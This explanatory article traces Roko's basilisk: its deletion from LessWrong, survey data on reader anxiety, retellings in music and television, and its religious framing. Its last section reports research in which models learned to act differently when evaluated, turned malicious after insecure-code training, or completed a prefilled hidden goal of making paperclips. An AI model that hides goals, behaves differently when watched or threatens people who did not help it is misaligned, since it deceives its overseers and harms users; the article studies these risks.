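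Yudkowsky gave his own explanation on Reddit in August 2014, writing that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock. He was shocked that Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, and had promptly posted it on the public internet. Even if the idea was wrong, Yudkowsky wrote, Roko had been willing to expose his readers to it while thinking it might be right.

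Explaining the deletion, Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's own scenario was correct. But it resembled a large class of other ideas, and he feared that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections. He thought none of these ideas could benefit their readers, so he saw no reason to keep the post up, however small the chance of harm. He likened the deletion to removing the deadly image from the walls in Langford's "BLIT". He admitted he should have made clear that his anger did not mean agreement, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

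Yudkowsky gave this account four years later and had a reputation to defend. Parts of it match his deletion notice, in which he hoped that the whole argument was false. His complaint in 2010 that Roko had increased the superintelligences' motive fits less well, because it suggests he thought this particular post had made things worse. Yudkowsky probably rejected Roko's argument but believed that something close to it had a real chance of working. A LessWrong user made a similar point in *Todays xkcd*, a discussion thread from November 2014, writing that Yudkowsky had denied the exact scenario but not that something like it could be dangerous.

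The ban is evidence about Yudkowsky, but very weak evidence of what the other members thought of Roko's argument, because he imposed it on them and many disliked it.

### xkcd and the end of the ban

The thread's title referred to *AI-Box Experiment*, a strip dated 21 November 2014 in Randall Munroe's popular webcomic xkcd. The strip is about Yudkowsky's experiment in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. A man explains that nobody could keep a superintelligent AI contained, because it can convince anyone of anything. Meanwhile his companion reaches for the box, but the AI turns out to want to stay inside.

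In the xkcd comic *AI-Box Experiment*, the basilisk appears only in the hover text, which the annotation site explain xkcd reproduces. The speaker is working to bring about a superintelligent AI that will forever torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". The joke is also a version of the rival-AI objection.

Many readers had to look the phrase up. A LessWrong member reported in *Todays xkcd* that searching for the names of the site and the basilisk returned RationalWiki's article first, and nothing from Yudkowsky or the LessWrong community on the first page. Another member said that Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored the subject on his own site for years.

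Yudkowsky posted a long comment on Reddit's xkcd forum attacking RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. The forum's moderators removed it under their rule about being nice, and later restored an edited version. Several LessWrong members told him he would do better to laugh at himself, and one proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Yudkowsky said the official policy was still to "go talk about it somewhere else", but he felt too lethargic to delete the thread.

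One participant thought LessWrong needed a plain factual page on the affair, but had not written it for fear that other members would delete it. LessWrong put up such a page in October 2015, when it lifted the ban, although moderators could still remove low-quality discussions. Bensinger announced the change and put much of the blame for the surrounding "mythology" on the ban, because members had been unable to explain their views and RationalWiki and *Slate* had therefore worked from rumours and fragments of old threads.

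### How many people believed it?

Nobody counted how many LessWrong users took the argument seriously in 2010. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer, later wrote, "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they did not know any such people. Another user guessed that fewer than ten of those who knew the argument believed it, while a somewhat larger group avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. If that guess is right, the ban caused some of the fear it was supposed to prevent. Both users were giving their impressions of a community they belonged to, without any data.

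Bensinger says that commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points. RationalWiki's editors also say that the thread contained extensive refutations, but they add that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk. One thread could easily have contained both reactions, but the original comments would be better evidence than either account.

A few people took the idea seriously in public. In 2013, Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, told fellow members of the neoreactionary movement, an anti-democratic political current, that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. *Roko's basilisk* also reports that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. It gives no number for these people or for the distressed readers who sent emails.

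Those emails still matter because many of the people who wrote them knew the idea was silly and were frightened anyway. In the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one user described the person most upset by the basilisk as inclined to "a combination of anxiety and obsession". Distress is therefore poor evidence that someone believed the argument, and the argument could have hurt people even if almost nobody accepted it.

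The only figures come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong members whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxiety about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxiety, but put it down to a general habit of worrying | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had felt none | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one in five of those who answered had felt some anxiety. Even a moment's unease years earlier would count, and the question did not cover whether the argument was sound. The survey was voluntary, and only about half of the 3,083 people who took it answered this question. Some of them may have first met the idea through *Slate* or xkcd. The figures are compatible with Gwern's remark, and they also show that the basilisk bothered some people.

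An earlier survey could have provided better evidence. Members had asked its organiser beforehand to include a question about the basilisk, but he replied that he wanted to "avoid beating a dead basilisk". One member objected that LessWrong was giving up the chance to show that most of its members disagreed with the ban. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), written by an outside critic ten years after the post, still describes it as unclear how seriously people had taken it.

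### Should Yudkowsky have deleted it?

The affair is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The ban gave an obscure argument the appeal of a secret. Some members told one another that the secret was fascinating and enjoyed getting round the censorship. The basilisk also gave critics a convenient insult. One LessWrong user wondered why it worked so much better than the old jibe about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Another answered that the basilisk is more embarrassing because it resembles a belief in hell, while cryonics resembles a belief in heaven.

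Yudkowsky's rule was to delete a possible information hazard whenever readers had nothing to gain from it. The rule works only if deletion reduces the number of people who see the idea. Suppose a post would reach *n* readers if left alone. Suppose also that deletion usually hides it from almost everyone, but fails with probability *f* and then multiplies the audience by *k*. The expected audience after deletion is roughly *f* × *k* × *n*, so deletion reduces the expected audience only if *f* × *k* is less than 1.

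In the comments on Bensinger's post, one user pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, and suggested that it might work 99 per cent of the time, with the basilisk a rare failure. If deletion fails 1 per cent of the time, it still reduces the expected audience unless a failure multiplies the audience more than a hundredfold. The basilisk spread from one forum thread to *Slate* and xkcd, so its multiple was probably far larger. A moderator who expects failures of this size needs to be much more than 99 per cent sure that deletion will work.

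The chance of failure also depends on how the moderator removes a post. The same user described how Reddit's moderators remove comments without telling the people who wrote them, and how a program on its technology forum deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky instead shouted at Roko publicly, then removed a thread that many members had already read. Bensinger argued that this was a mistake whether or not the danger was real. If someone might have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it with a public scolding, and if nobody could, there was no reason to keep the ban going for years.

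Some readers are at more risk than others, so the size of the audience is not all that matters. The ban left anxious members of LessWrong unable to discuss their fears on the site where they had acquired them. A defender of the ban can say that most people met the basilisk as a joke, which rarely gives anyone nightmares. That may be true of xkcd's readers, but it does not help those LessWrong members.

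The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives different advice in a paper on information hazards: "In many cases, the best response is no response". He means that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. According to *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong members often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas, and the others voted nearly all of them down and forgot them. Roko's post might well have been forgotten too if LessWrong had followed Bostrom's advice.

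Silence, however, would not have helped the person with nightmares, and it would have left the post up for others like them to find. Those readers needed to see why the argument fails, and commenters had already begun explaining this when Yudkowsky deleted their comments. Even in 2014, he was reluctant to explain it himself because he held that experts should never discuss information hazards in public, even to show why a proposed one fails. In practice, this principle leaves the public explanation to people who know less or care less about the danger.

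One unusual case doesn't show how to handle every hazard. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether or not readers take them seriously, and rebutting them doesn't make them safer. Another commenter on Bensinger's post observed that much dangerous knowledge is protected by being tedious, because experts put it on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook that few people can follow. Roko's post was dense and full of jargon, so it had some of the same protection until Yudkowsky's reaction gave outsiders a reason to work through it.

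## The basilisk in news, music, television and jokes since 2015

In 2015, the year LessWrong lifted its ban, the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk into the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The name is a pun on Roko's basilisk and rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Grimes said the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". Viewers had to know the thought experiment to understand the pun, and Grimes later said that three years passed before anybody did.

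### Grimes and Musk

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was the person who understood it. In spring 2018 he thought of the same pun, looked it up online, found that Grimes had already used it and contacted her on Twitter. They appeared together on 7 May at the Met Gala, a fashion event in New York. By coincidence, Roko's original post had mentioned Musk.

Reporters covering the couple now had to explain the basilisk. That month The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, explained Newcomb's problem and Pascal's wager before discussing the romance. A humour column in the Canadian magazine Maclean's began by warning that reading it might entrap the reader in an AI conspiracy to doom humanity, and added that only truly brilliant people were clever enough to be terrified. *Slate* had made the same kind of joke four years earlier. The basilisk had given somebody nightmares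 in 2010, but the danger of reading about it was now becoming a stock opening for light journalism. In July a play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran in a Methodist church as part of a fringe festival in Washington, DC.

Grimes returned to the subject in November 2018 with the song "We Appreciate Power". Business Insider quoted a press release from her record label, 4AD, which said she wrote the song from the point of view of a girl group that makes propaganda for AI, modelled on the North Korean band Moranbong. According to the release, listening to the song would show support for "the future General AI overlords" and make them "less likely to delete your offspring". TIME later quoted one of the lyrics, "AI will reward us when it reigns".

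The press release does not name the basilisk, but Paper (2018), an American culture magazine, made the connection. The joke keeps Roko's idea of a future AI that judges people by what they did before it existed, but people can be safe by playing a song instead of giving up all their disposable income.

*Paper* also reported that Grimes firmly believed in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which it described as a loose theory about preserving human beings. Eight years after Roko attacked CEV, the proposal had become part of a pop star's image, with a different meaning and without his criticism. It is hard to tell how serious Grimes was. According to *TIME*, some fans thought the lyric flippant, but she then "doubled down" on her devotion to future AI overlords and released software that lets other people sing in her voice. Even if her enthusiasm for AI was sincere, nothing she said about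 the character or the song suggests that she feared the basilisk.

### Fiction, "Plaything" and the commentary of 2026

In the short story *Roko's Wager* (Sci Phi Journal, 2022), the basilisk becomes real because people have heard of it. Engineers who know game theory accept the argument and help to build the AI. The narrator calls the believers' earlier silence "a kind of reverse-evangelism" because they had to keep their news to themselves, unlike Christians who feel obliged to tell everyone they meet the good news.

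"Plaything" probably has the largest audience of any work that alludes to the basilisk. It is an episode of *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's television series about technology and its dangers, and Netflix released it on 10 April 2025. Hatchett (2025) summarises the plot on Netflix's site in *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'*. In 1994 Cameron, a games journalist, steals a program containing small digital creatures, the Thronglets. He spends decades supplying them with computing power and kills a man who has been slaughtering them for fun. Finally he helps them send a signal that is meant to merge them with every human mind.

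The basilisk comes up once, when Cameron's boss tells him that the programmer who made the Thronglets was ranting about a "basilisk" when he deleted them. According to *Plaything (Black Mirror)*, Ed Power of the *Telegraph* took this as an allusion to Roko. Hatchett's long account of the episode doesn't mention the word. Cameron does sacrifice a great deal to serve a growing artificial mind, but he acts out of devotion, and the Thronglets do not punish people for failing to create them. Brooker told Hatchett that he had left it ambiguous whether the ending was good or bad.

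The six-episode season opened with 7.1 million views on Netflix, according to TheWrap's *‘You’ Season 5 Debuts as Netflix’s Most-Watched Show of the Week*. In the week of 14 April it had 10.6 million and was the most-watched English-language series on the service (Doyle, 2025, *Black Mirror Assumes the No. 1 Spot on the English TV List*). A later Netflix report put the total at 31 million, according to Hello!'s *Netflix's 'astounding' most-streamed show of 2025 revealed* (2025). These figures don't show how many people watched "Plaything", and its passing reference would have taught viewers very little about Roko's argument.

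By 2026 the basilisk was familiar enough for Albert Burneko to use it as a symbol of the whole AI industry in *What If We Could Have A Future?*, an angry essay published in Defector on 9 September. Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had written on Twitter that people building AI really did believe it could kill everyone, and one put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Burneko argued that people in the industry make such predictions to get the public to accept AI as inevitable and stop asking whether anyone should build it. He called this the basic trick of Roko's basilisk, which "makes the future into the past".

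The engineers' posts that Burneko quotes are about extinction and contain no threat of punishment. People have a reason to stop building an AI that would kill everybody, whereas Roko's AI gives them a reason to hurry. Burneko treats both ideas as ways of ruling out a choice. His criticism is partly fair when applied to someone who predicts a catastrophe and keeps working towards it, but he acknowledges that one of the two engineers had resigned. The criticism doesn't fit Roko well, because Roko wanted people to choose a different kind of AI.

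### What the retellings change

The table compares Roko's version with four later ones.

| Version | Whom the AI punishes | Why | Is the AI benevolent? | Objections mentioned | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko, 2010 | People who knew about existential risk and did not give all they could | To make donors foresee the punishment and give more | Yes | Roko concedes that readers may doubt anyone would act on the threat | Argument |
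| The Conversation, 2018 | People who do not help, or who resist | To deter resistance | Unclear | Only that everything depends on whether one believes in the basilisk | Explanation with jokes |
| Paper, 2018 | People who tried to halt or slow its progress | It sees them as enemies of its goal | Its makers want to "better" humanity | None | Warning, partly playful |
| 4AD's press release, 2018 | By implication, the children of people who have not shown support | Not stated | Not stated | None | Joke |
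| Defector, 2026 | People who foresaw it and hindered it or refused to take part | Not stated | Not stated | Moral objections only | Polemic |

All four leave out the step the argument depends on, that people can predict what the AI will do and that the AI chooses its policy with their predictions in mind. *The Conversation* comes closest, since it describes Newcomb's problem, but in that problem the machine predicts the human. Without this step, readers cannot see the best objection to the basilisk, that their fears would be the same whatever a real AI later decided to do. None of the four explains that Roko was criticising a plan for building AI.

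Some retellings also change the victims, who in Roko's argument are half-hearted supporters. *Paper* replaces them with opponents, and *The Conversation* begins with people who fail to help and ends with those who "opposed or resisted". Making the victims opponents makes the story easier to follow, because explaining why a ruler would punish enemies takes no unusual decision theory. The press release and *Defector* also extend the danger to the victims' children or descendants, who play no part in Roko's argument.

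The AI generally becomes harsher. Roko wrote of "a living hell", and both 2018 articles make the punishment eternal. LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* is much milder than any of them, since its Bob "outputs things Alice dislikes". Roko's AI would also save lives, whereas in *The Conversation* people who help to create it guarantee their own obsolescence. The same article says that Pascal's wager and the basilisk both assume "a vengeful Almighty", but later says that the AI is not "deliberately vengeful". Only *Paper* clearly keeps the good intentions behind the AI. None of the four calls the AI evil, as *Slate* did, but the press release and *Defector* give readers no reason to think otherwise. Four examples cannot show how common these changes are across the thousands of posts and videos about the basilisk.

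### The basilisk as implicit religion

*The Conversation* and *Slate* both used religious language, and so did many of the people on LessWrong who first discussed the argument. Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, proposed in *dont read this post* (Singler 2016) to study this language without judging whether the argument works. She wanted to know how people who define themselves as rational and secular draw a moral boundary between themselves and religion, and what happens when one of them comes up with an idea that resembles hell.

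Singler's full article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, uses the concept of implicit religion, which scholars apply to secular commitments that take a religious form. The basilisk story has several parallels with religion. A being of enormous power judges each person's conduct and can bring back the dead, as simulations, to punish them. People who have heard the message have a duty that the ignorant do not. She found it significant that these forms had returned among LessWrong's members, who presented the perfecting of human reason as the opposite of religion and mocked believers as "Goddists".

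Her sources were mostly public texts, including comments by Yudkowsky from 2010 and 2014, RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post, and the article in *Slate*. She also used threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, in one of which a user claimed to have slain it with a mirror, and cited a page about The Game, an internet joke in which anyone who thinks of The Game loses it. In later work she described her method on LessWrong as mainly "lurking", or reading a forum without posting, and contrasted the forum with a transhumanist conference of about 60 people that she attended in person. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as suffering and death.

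That later work draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas's argument that people find dirt disturbing because it is "matter out of place". Singler suggests that AI disturbs people as "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case, since it seems to influence people now although it does not exist yet.

LessWrong's members supplied some of the best evidence for her reading. A few said they had first heard the same idea as children in Sunday school. In the community's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question about religion had no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without a religion. Most of the people who recognised hell in Roko's post had probably grown up in families where somebody believed in hell, or at least belonged to a church that taught it.

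The basilisk's resemblance to religious ideas is weaker evidence that it served anyone as a religion. Nobody is known to have worshipped it, and most of its first readers rejected the argument. An important difference from Pascal's wager is that people would have to build Roko's AI, whereas God's existence does not depend on what they do. Singler's 2016 summary blurs this difference by calling the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable". Her sources include *Slate* and RationalWiki, so some of the religious framing may have come from outsiders trying to make LessWrong look like a cult.

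The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats Roko as a "literal" example of religious belief in the technology industry, while acknowledging that readers may object to the word. Kwiatkowski's *Punished by the Future* analyses discussions in rationalist communities and the reactions to them. It calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology", one that ordinary people make for themselves, here in online forums. Kwiatkowski argues that the horror of the basilisk lies less in the punishment than in a world where a person's worth depends only on usefulness to a machine. Burneko reached a similar view from politics. Both describe the basilisk that circulates today better than they describe Roko's post, in which the threat was a reason to reject the machine.

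*There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (2024), an article in *Religions*, warns that attention to the most extreme hopes and fears about AI may obscure larger facts about the technology. Jokes may have the same effect. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) list the basilisk among the "monstrous motifs" that people turn into memes when they discuss AI on social media, alongside two of Lovecraft's monsters, Cthulhu and the shoggoth. A respondent quoted in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* complained that the basilisk was so ridiculous that it had stopped most people, on LessWrong and elsewhere, from thinking about more plausible ideas of acausal trade. Another found it silly and mildly off-putting, and said that it set up a "Rational Devil" opposite the superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah".

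### Distress among readers

In the 2016 survey, about one respondent in five reported feeling some anxiety about the basilisk. On another question, about how long the worry had lasted, 714 of the 1,518 people who answered said they had never worried about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | Number |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | 237 |
| A minute | 298 |
| An hour | 176 |
| One to three days | 68 |
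| A week | 12 |
| A month or longer | 13 |

Of the people who had worried, 88 per cent did so for an hour at most. The survey's organiser gave 94 per cent, but that is the share of everyone who answered, including those who had never worried. The 13 people who had worried longest include four who had worried for years. These answers do not fully match those to the earlier question, since far more people reported a period of worry than reported any anxiety. Many of those who chose "a few seconds" may have meant only that they had wondered about the argument.

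Anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, made anxiety about the basilisk much more likely. Autism also raised the likelihood, but by less. This fits LessWrong members' impression that the argument mostly hurt people already prone to obsessive worry.

In answer to another question, 75 people, or 5 per cent, said the argument was correct. Another 339 said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 said it was not correct. The organiser had expected fewer believers, and there are reasons to doubt some of the 75. Eight of them admitted that they did not know what the thought experiment was. Only about half of the 75 thought that ideas like the basilisk were dangerous because of decision theory, although anyone who really accepted Roko's argument should have thought so. However, some believers may have kept quiet out of embarrassment.

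The survey also provides a rough test of the accusation that MIRI makes money from the basilisk. People who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but their donations came to $6,601, about 5 per cent of the total, which was in line with their share of respondents. The organiser suspected that people who could worry about the basilisk already worried about AI in general and donated for that reason. The survey results don't show whether they gave for that reason or out of fear of the basilisk, and a single false answer about a large gift could have changed the totals.

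All these people belonged to LessWrong or to communities that grew out of it, and they had usually learned of the basilisk there or in closely connected places. When asked where they had read the argument, 323 named Roko's own post and 314 named RationalWiki, while only 71 named a news article and 61 named xkcd. There appear to be no comparable figures for people who discovered the basilisk through Grimes, a video or *Black Mirror*.

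The evidence for that wider audience consists of individual remarks. Singler quotes a Twitter exchange from June 2018 as an example of the basilisk affecting someone's life decisions. One user wrote that if every child born from now on were going to suffer "in a Roko's basilisk way", they would choose not to have any. The statement is conditional, and the user had raised the possibility as a hypothetical question, so it is weak evidence of what they planned or feared. Someone who was seriously distressed might well have said nothing in public.

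### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The best-known person to have taken the basilisk seriously is Ziz LaSota, a blogger once close to the rationalist community around LessWrong. She is the central figure in a small group that outsiders call the Zizians. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe she would be "tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs if she kept trying to save the world.

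LaSota's fear was close to the reverse of Roko's scenario, since she expected hostile AIs to punish her for trying to save the world, not for doing too little. Critics of the basilisk had used the possibility of such rival AIs as an objection to it, but LaSota seems to have found them more frightening than Roko's original AI.

People associated with the group face allegations of violence, including killings. LaSota's blog is good evidence of what she believed when she wrote it, but it does not show what the others believed or that her belief caused any of these acts. Her fear by itself was a reason to give up trying to save the world, but it gave her no obvious reason to hurt anyone. Connecting the basilisk with the violence would require evidence that the people who carried out a particular attack had the basilisk in mind when they decided on it.

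The group also had many other ideas. *The Zizians*, an early document by a pseudonymous critic, Mojave, discusses the basilisk alongside functional decision theory, a theory about the two hemispheres of the brain, and moral progress. Under the heading "Cult Tactics", it lists trying to sleep with one half of the brain at a time, cutting members off from the people who supported them, and giving them new identities. The document is hostile and its author is anonymous, so its details need independent confirmation. If the details are right, isolation and loss of sleep are at least as plausible a cause of harm as a thought experiment that thousands of other people have read.

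Longreads, recommending Evan Ratliff's *Wired* investigation of the group, likewise lists the basilisk with timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the same community, offered the *Times* a broader explanation that does not depend on the basilisk. She pointed to the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, which she considered "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

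## The case that it gives language models a separate pattern of a punishing AI

Language models learn from the same web pages about the basilisk that people read. If models pick up ideas about how AIs behave from what people write about AI, they could learn from the basilisk a punishing-AI template, a pattern in which an AI punishes people for failing to create, serve or obey it.

Fiction contains many hostile AIs, and many writers have warned that a real AI might kill everyone. But the AI in those warnings usually isn't hostile to people. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* explains that a badly designed superintelligence might destroy humanity as a side effect of doing something else. Roko's AI, by contrast, judges what each person did and makes some of them suffer for it. If models learn that idea, the basilisk is an obvious possible source.

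### Who has made the claim

Almost nobody has made this claim about the basilisk specifically. Shuja Haider came closest in *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), a Viewpoint Magazine essay on AI and the far right. Haider argued that Roko had given the idea to a future AI, because that AI would learn from an archive that included his post. The archive would also include the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the AI "may not distinguish between them the way we do".

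Haider attributes the point about Roko to Yudkowsky. But when Yudkowsky complained in 2010, he did not say that an AI would get the idea from Roko's post, and a superintelligence could presumably think of blackmail without help. The worry about the archive makes more sense for a language model, which learns what to write from its training text. However, Haider was writing before today's chatbots and did not explain how text about the basilisk would change what an AI does.

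Other writers have made the claim about AI discourse in general. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, hypothesized that training models on text about misbehaving AIs makes them misbehave, which he calls self-fulfilling misalignment. For example, a model that learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals would become more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner called for experiments, and in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

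Anthropic thinks that misbehaviour by its models came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a 2026 news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. A LessWrong post, *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, goes further and says that future systems will build their behaviour partly from what people write about AI.

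These claims are about a whole body of writing. They apply to the basilisk only if a model learns it as a distinct figure and an assistant might draw on it. One comment under Turner's post gives some support to the first condition. The commenter objected to calling misaligned AIs evil, even one that wiped out humanity to avoid being shut down, unless it was "specifically spiteful or punitive". Roko's AI is punitive, so it differs from the usual picture of a misaligned AI. But Turner also told pessimists about AI to keep sharing their opinions, partly because their silence would make no difference among trillions of other words and word fragments. That reasoning counts against the view that a single thought experiment matters.

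### How a statement could become behaviour

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed account of the mechanism. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe, and it learns to do the same for the AIs in its pretraining text.

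According to the theory, someone who uses the finished product is still talking to a character the model is writing, called the Assistant, and each example in post-training is evidence about what that character is like. This would explain why a model that researchers trained to answer simple requests for code with insecure code also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than other people to be malicious, so the training made the whole character more malicious. The model did not change in this way when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, because doing what the user asks is not a sign of malice.

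Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues infer that the Assistant will take after the AIs in the pretraining text, and they regret that so many of these are like the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, calls this "concerning baggage". Researchers have found some evidence for this inference inside the models, where ordinary conversations with an assistant commonly activate features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and to computer-controlled characters in video games.

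The basilisk would be one more AI that the Assistant could come to resemble. Roko's post has no scenes or dialogue, so a model would have to learn about his AI mainly from statements about it. A 2023 experiment described by Marks and colleagues suggests that statements can be enough. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" but gave it no examples of German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German.

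In a similar experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. The documents said that it adds type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles, only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. This result is closer to the basilisk in one way, because the model learned a rule about when to do something, and "punish the people who knew and did not help" is also a rule of that kind.

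The conditions in both experiments were much more favourable than those on the web. The researchers chose training text that consistently described a named AI, and the model either already had that name or was told to answer as that AI. Text about the basilisk describes an unnamed future superintelligence and often explains why the argument fails, and nobody normally tells an assistant that it is that AI. Developers also train assistants not to threaten people, whereas they have no reason to train them out of answering in German. So the Pangolin result shows that a model can turn a description into behaviour, but not that it would do so with a disputed description of some other AI. The insecure-code result is another reason for doubt. What the model learned there depended on the context of the examples, so an article mocking the basilisk might mainly teach a model that people mock it.

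Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a Lovecraft monster with its own alien goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. If they are right, stories about AI might shape the mask without changing the monster. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system with no goals, and any apparent intention belongs to the character. The argument about the basilisk works best on that view. It would weaken if longer post-training made assistants less like characters from the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues think this could happen, although they had not noticed it in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

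### Claude's paperclips

The closest precedent for a thought experiment appearing in a model's output involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Marks and colleagues asked the model "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" and wrote the start of its answer, a private thought that broke off after "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips". It reasoned that nobody could detect this goal unless it raised the subject, so it could be helpful and still keep its secret. It then gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer.

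The paperclip goal comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paperclips. The authors find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. They think the model had to produce a plausible secret goal for an AI character and took one from the AIs in its pretraining text.

The prompt contributed a great deal by establishing that the Assistant had a secret goal and meant to hide it, which left the model to fill in the goal. A person finishing the same sentence might well write "making paperclips" as a joke. Claude did nothing to pursue the goal in its answer, and the authors do not report how often it gave similar replies. The example therefore shows that a thought experiment can supply a motive for an AI character once a prompt has called for one. The authors also say that assistants early in post-training sometimes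 express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips. They do not mention a planted thought in those cases, so the association may not depend entirely on leading prompts.

The paperclip precedent is useful to people who worry about the basilisk because paperclips also became famous through an argument about AI rather than a film. A matching test might begin the Assistant's thought with "This user knew about me and did not help, so I should" and let the model finish it. Marks and colleagues report no such test. The result would be hard to interpret because the prompt would already contain most of the basilisk, and a model that described eternal torment could have taken it from older ideas of hell.

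Models can at least tell the basilisk from other figures. In a conversation published as *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology* (2022), a user called Lincoln asked an AI whether the basilisk was a technological version of Satan. The AI answered that people usually believe Satan acts from evil and the basilisk from self-preservation. Lincoln had raised the subject, so the exchange is evidence only of what the model could say about the basilisk, not of how it would behave. The answer also gets the motive wrong, since self-preservation drives HAL and many other fictional AIs but not Roko's. The model may have had only a vague idea of the basilisk and added the traits of a standard villain.

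A standard villain can also appear without anyone asking for it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes a character made in July 2024 on Butterflies, a social media app for AI characters. Lewis designed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. At first it posted pictures of a brooding metal humanoid in a beret, but within hours it had become a malevolent AI set on destroying cities with drones and malicious code. The theory of personas predicts something like this when a model has to produce an AI character and a familiar one is available. But this character was much closer to Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, than to the basilisk.

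### Comparison with AM, Skynet and HAL

According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko's AI differs from AM, HAL and Skynet because it is supposed to be the friendly AI and punishes people out of a utilitarian duty. The table lists three other differences.

| | Roko's basilisk | AM | Skynet | HAL 9000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Argument | Short story | Films | Film and novel |
| **Why it harms people** | To make people help it earlier | Hatred | It sees humans as a threat | They plan to disconnect it |
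| **Whom it harms** | People who knew and did not help | The last five humans | Humanity | Its ship's crew |
| **How it starts out** | Benevolent | As a war computer | As a defence system | As a helpful ship's computer |
| **Does it involve the reader?** | Yes | No | No | No |

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so whether any of them would make a model more likely to apply the pattern to itself is a judgement based on the theory and experiments above.

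The strongest support for this case is probably that Roko's basilisk is an argument. A story describes what one machine did, while Roko's argument is about what a very intelligent AI with good aims would conclude, and an assistant might count as a lesser member of that class. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a ready-made chain of reasons might be easier for them to reuse than a plot. But the objections are arguments too, and a model that learned Roko's reasoning from a typical web page may have learned the objections from the same page.

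Developers train assistants to be kind, so a model would have to drop that character completely to behave like AM. An AI that punishes people for the sake of a good result could keep more of that character, which in principle makes the pattern easier for an assistant to adopt. But the assistant would still have to accept torture as a means, and popular retellings often leave out the incentive, so a model would not learn the pattern from many of the texts. Marks and colleagues describe a simpler way an assistant could become vengeful. If the Assistant believes that humans have mistreated it, the model may also write it as resentful and ready to sabotage its developer. A model could learn this from many stories about mistreated people, without the basilisk.

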